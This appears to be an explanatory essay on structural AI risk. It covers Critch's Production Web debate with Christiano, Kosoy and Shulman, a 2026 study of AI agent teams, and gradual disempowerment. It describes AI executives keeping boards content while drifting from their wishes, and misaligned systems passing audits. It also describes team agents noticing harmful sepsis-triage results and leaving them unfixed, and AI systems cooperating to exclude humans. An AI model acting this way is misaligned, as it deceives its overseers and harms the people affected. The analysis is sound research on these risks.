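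Sam Clarke, who wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* with Jess Whittlestone, later doubted that a structural category was worth having. Things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often a complicated mixture of all three. One could call a risk structural if it is "mostly" due to incentives, but Clarke finds it unclear what "mostly" means. A commenter on the same post suggested borrowing a scale from law, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to accidents nobody could have expected. The scale would make the middle of TASRA's tree more precise, because willful indifference there covers both known side effects and recklessness. But it grades the state of mind of one actor at a time, so it can't describe a harm to which many actors each contribute a little.

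Current catalogues classify such cases differently. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from published frameworks, classifies each risk by cause and by subject. Its causal labels cover whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether they did so intentionally, and whether it happened before or after deployment. Its subject categories place multi-agent risks with the failures and limitations of AI systems, and competitive dynamics with socioeconomic and environmental harms. The Production Web involves both multi-agent risks and competitive dynamics. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, has three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its 2026 edition discusses effects on jobs and human autonomy as systemic risks. These broad effects on society could come from one dominant company's product or from competition among many companies.

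### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied diffusion of responsibility on a much smaller scale, among AI agents working together on one project. They took the idea partly from research on bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Each team had one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The researchers compared the teams' work with that of a single agent, testing five models and running each arrangement about 30 times.

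In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No software could meet both goals on the data provided, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weakest models. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

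To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Agents in teams did these things less often, and sometimes noticed a problem but left it to someone else. On the sepsis task, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on average across the models. Once the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 4 points. On the news task it shrank only from 12 points to 10, which was not a statistically significant change. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the agents' behaviour, so their evidence that working in a team lowered safety is stronger than their evidence for why it did.

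Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. In the best remedy, the project manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software. This brought teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, and nearly did so on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6.

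The experiment resembles TASRA's Type 1 in that agents that behave well alone can do worse together, because each attends to its own part. But the teams had a common goal and did not compete, and in practice a company running such a team would be accountable for it. If the team's software harmed society by mistake, the harm would count as bigger or worse than expected in TASRA's tree. The remedy also depends on a single owner, who can appoint a safety lead and let it change everyone's work. Competing companies have no common owner, so a regulator would need comparable authority over all of them, possibly across several countries.

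## Would it be enough for each AI system to serve its user?

The main objection to Critch's argument is that the disasters he describes would not happen if each AI system really served its user. Several researchers raised it in the comments on his 2021 post. If they are right, ordinary work on aligning one AI system with one user (single/single alignment) would prevent the Production Web.

### Are the companies already misaligned?

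The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why the shareholders in the story do so badly. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but would use the proceeds for its shareholders. If food and oxygen were running short, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories. It would also warn its board about where things were heading. The companies in the story don't look after their shareholders in these ways, so Christiano concluded that they are misaligned in the usual sense, and that the story describes a risk only to the extent that they are.

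Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. His automated chief executives start out closely aligned with their boards, but the boards give up some of that alignment when they drop check-ins to keep pace with rivals, as in the example of the two boards. Critch also warned against treating "almost perfectly aligned" as "aligned", because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. An economy of AI systems would make many millions of decisions, but this arithmetic is alarming only if one bad decision can cause disaster and nobody corrects mistakes.

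Christiano was willing to talk about degrees of alignment, but he thought these systems fell far short. He considered a system clearly misaligned if it keeps its board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board wants. Another commenter suspected that the two men had different check-ins in mind. If a small team can do the check-in within a couple of days, a system that skips it starts out only slightly misaligned, but Christiano's description fits better if the check-in takes a large part of the human effort that went into training the system.

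Critch's reply is strongest at the beginning of the story, where it is easy to believe that a board would cut back on meetings to keep up with a rival. Christiano's objection is strongest at the end, because an obedient chief executive would bring the meetings back when told to. The board could therefore reverse its decision, although the company would fall behind. For the story to end in extinction, boards must keep refusing to fall behind until they can no longer give the order.

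According to a further comment, a company can raise its share price in ways that hurt its own shareholders, such as by polluting the town where one of them lives or ruining another company whose shares they own. In such cases, an AI system that obediently pursued the share price would harm the people it was supposed to benefit. This supports Critch's critique, since it means that the institutions AI systems obey may themselves be poorly aligned with people.

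### Could the AI systems make the bargain themselves?

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, accepted that AI systems serving different users might get stuck in an outcome bad for all of them. But she argued that people who had solved single/single alignment could ask their AI systems to design more cooperative ones. The systems would have a reason to become cooperative even if they saw only a small chance of their rivals doing the same. Another commenter asked why the automated chief executives wouldn't each notice the danger, propose a deal to their boards and negotiate with one another.

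Critch answered that boards might already have told them to move too fast for such conversations. He also pointed to antitrust law, which can stop competitors from making agreements. In *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* (2020), Critch had called it "a terrible idea" to leave questions of collective choice to future AI systems, because people would be less able to check whether the answers were reasonable. He also worried that AI systems might become so good at cooperating with one another that they left humans out.

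Given Kosoy's argument, very capable, loyal systems are unlikely to fail just because they negotiate badly. But a system that can draft a good treaty may be unable to make a government sign it, and the deal has to be made while people can still enforce it. Kosoy called the reduction to single/single alignment plausible and wanted more research. She also pointed out that aligned systems may have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, and suspected that the aligned systems would need a considerable head start.

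### Warnings to the great powers

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term risks of AI, thought that a few governments could enforce such a deal. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of over $40 trillion, and China's was over $14 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that unregulated competition was going to kill everyone, including them. Shulman expected governments to treat this threat like nuclear war, which they have so far avoided, rather than like climate change, where much of the harm falls on other people. He concluded that reasonably good single/single alignment would remove most of the risk.

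He made an exception for the possibility that AI would let tiny companies or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them. The online post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* starts from a more pessimistic position but reaches a similar view, concluding that humanity could probably survive several human-controlled superintelligent systems if only a handful of governments had them.

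Another commenter offered a version of the Flash War in which nobody disobeys or knowingly takes a huge risk. The AI systems are loyal but incompetent. Leaders hand over military decisions because they wrongly believe the systems are good at making them. The systems commit to immediate retaliation and sincerely persuade the leaders that this is safe. Something triggers the commitments, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene.

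Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to systems so bad at the job, since an AI system capable enough to be given nuclear weapons should also be able to forecast the danger. The commenter replied that leaders might see a system do well in many other fields and assume it was good at this one too. Competition could also push them to deploy it before testing it properly. They might be able to judge its competence only if researchers had already built realistic tests of how AI systems handle conflict.

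The counterexample shows that obedience isn't enough without competence. But Shulman was arguing about advisers that are both honest and very capable, so the counterexample mainly applies to the period before such advisers exist. Critch had a different answer, which applies even when the advisers are good. He thought control might be lost through changes too small to make leaders call a meeting. An adviser could still report the trend, but leaders would have to act on a forecast while each step made their country richer.

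### What it costs to keep human values

Christiano thought competition would wear down human values extremely slowly. He imagined one group that saves and invests 95% of its income and spends the rest on living well, while everyone else saves and invests 99%. He estimated that the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

The fall is smaller if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate. The group's growth rate is then 95/99 of everyone else's, so its wealth grows by a factor of 10,000<sup>95/99</sup>, or about 6,900. Its share falls to 6,900/10,000, or about 69%, of what it was. The table also gives the result for lower saving rates, assuming the group is a small part of the economy.

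| Group's saving rate | Final share, compared with its starting share | Growth in the group's own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| 75% | 11% | 1,100-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 105-fold |

Christiano's conclusion holds if human values cost about 4% of income, but not if they cost half. He expected the cost to be low, because a rich economy could keep people safe and comfortable using a small part of its output. Taxes also usually transfer far more than that from high savers to low savers.

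Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run. He was concerned about the early period, when companies that ignore human values might grow much faster. By the same arithmetic, a company that grew half as fast as its rivals because people had to approve its decisions would end up with about 1% of its original share. Nobody in the exchange had measured how large this handicap would be.

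The group that saves half its income still ends up about 105 times richer than it began, even though its share of total wealth shrinks. It is in danger only if others can use their greater wealth to take its property, outbid it for land and water, or spoil the environment it needs. Christiano named insecure property rights and war as the most obvious ways for such competition to do harm, and thought people should look for agreements to prevent them.

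Critch then described how a faster group might come to dominate. Two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture develops that cares mainly about efficiency and power. It makes A more productive, so B has to tolerate a similar subculture or fall behind. The two subcultures cooperate easily because they want similar things, and together they overwhelm the cultures they came from.

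Christiano asked for a concrete example of this cooperation. He argued that an American manufacturer that freely gave its knowledge to Chinese rivals would lose to one that sold it, so he saw no reason for the two countries' industries to cooperate better than the countries themselves. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other lower prices if both gained. But that is an ordinary bargain, and companies with humane owners could make it too. This leaves a gap in Critch's account, which requires production to be easier to bargain over than human survival. He suggested that it might be easier because production is a simple objective, while human values are hard to specify.

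### Disagreement about what researchers should do

In the 2020 post, Critch gave ten research fields subjective scores out of 10 for how much they help to prevent human extinction and comparable disasters. Preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want, got 1. Interpretability, which tries to make the reasoning of AI systems understandable, got 8, as did work on accountability. Computational social choice, which studies how algorithms can combine many people's preferences into a group decision, got 7.

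Critch gave high scores to research that could help governments make demands of AI companies. A company can more easily dismiss a rule as unworkable if the technique it requires is ten years away than if researchers have already published that technique. Interpretability might also let institutions understand one another's AI systems well enough to cooperate. He called alignment research "generally unhelpful to existential safety" because it would bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties.

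Christiano questioned this last step. Suppose a company releases a product once its reliability and speed add up to a high enough score. Research on reliability would then lead to more reliable products, as well as earlier ones. Critch thought companies cared so much about reliability that they would release a system as soon as it reached the level they needed, so better research would mostly bring the date forward. Christiano replied that the boards in the Production Web accept less reliable alignment in return for speed. Critch answered that reliability only has to pass a threshold, and that companies would set that threshold by what gives them an advantage over their rivals. They left the question unresolved, partly because companies keep their release plans confidential.

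If boards give up control to gain speed, some should choose differently when keeping control slows them down less, and Critch admitted that this would make the trade less tempting. His case for working on something else therefore depends largely on that work being neglected. He expected companies to pay for alignment anyway, since they want their products to do as they are told, but expected few people to fund research on cooperation between competitors. Christiano was less sure that companies would do enough, because a misaligned system that pleases the board and passes its audits may be good enough to sell.

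In his Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah judged that the Production Web depends on failures of both alignment and coordination, and that greatly reducing either would make the story implausible. He still guessed that an additional technical researcher would usually do more good by working on alignment, but thought the person's interest in the topic mattered more. Critch agreed about the two failures and about the importance of interest. He said he objected only that almost none of the people worried about extinction were working on cooperation, and was not asking alignment researchers to quit.

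Critch later made this point more mildly in *Safety Isn't Safety Without a Social Model*, arguing that technical work on safety or alignment does not inevitably help humanity and asking technical staff to think explicitly about how others will apply their ideas.

### Critch's changing estimates

In the 2021 exchange, Critch put the chance of a fatal race to the bottom this century at 10% or more. In such a race, two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out against its will. He put the chance of a single system or group taking over the world at about 3% at most.

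By October 2024 Critch was far more pessimistic. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he estimates an 85% chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI. He gives 35% to losing control of one of the first AGI systems, and another 50% to people gradually ceding control of the Earth to AI afterwards. He expects most of the gradual risk to fall between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the decade after that. In the comments on the LessWrong version, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he confirms that the two figures do not overlap. His figures therefore imply that even if humanity kept control of the first AGI systems, the chance of later extinction would be 50/65, or about 77%.

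The 2021 and 2024 numbers are not directly comparable, because the earlier ones were bounds and described somewhat different events. Still, Critch's higher 2024 estimate for an early loss of control brings him closer to the critics who thought alignment mattered most. All these figures are his personal judgements, and he does not derive them from a model in either post.

Critch has also changed his explanation of the gradual risk. In his 2021 account, every board wished the others would slow down. In 2024, he expected between 1% and 10% of people to knowingly accept a machine economy that replaces humanity, and to gain power by helping to build it. He calls this attitude successionism, and bases the estimate partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI. Obedient AI doesn't prevent this outcome, because it may obey people who don't mind if humanity ends. The newer argument answers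 Christiano and Shulman better, but it brings the risk closer to misuse, since some people now knowingly contribute to the harm.

Critch proposes strengthening industries that serve people and not machines, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that they have a commercial interest in keeping humans alive. One commenter on the LessWrong version asked how people could protect these industries without economic, political or military power. Critch answered that people must, almost by definition, keep some power over machines, and that healthcare is one place where they still have it. Another commenter pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. In this commenter's view, the harder task is to agree that extinction is coming and on which policy would prevent it, and AI could help with both.

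### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of the argument. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, buy, vote and take part. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, this need weakens, and so do formal controls such as voting and consumer choice. Losing influence in one area can speed up its loss in another, for example when companies use their wealth to influence politics. People could permanently lose their influence without any sudden takeover.

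In the Production Web, governments mostly fail because companies outpace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that governments themselves may come to depend less on their citizens. That is a problem for Shulman's argument, because an adviser loyal to the government is not necessarily loyal to the public.

One proposal is to give everyone a capable AI representative that watches over their interests, explains what is happening and negotiates for them. This would remove much of the ignorance that gradual disempowerment depends on. But people have done too little about climate change despite decades of clear scientific warnings. Gradual disempowerment is more like climate change than nuclear war, since the harm comes slowly and each step can benefit whoever takes it. A representative also needs some power behind it, such as a vote that counts or property that others respect. The proposal is therefore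 most convincing if people adopt it early, while institutions still depend on them.
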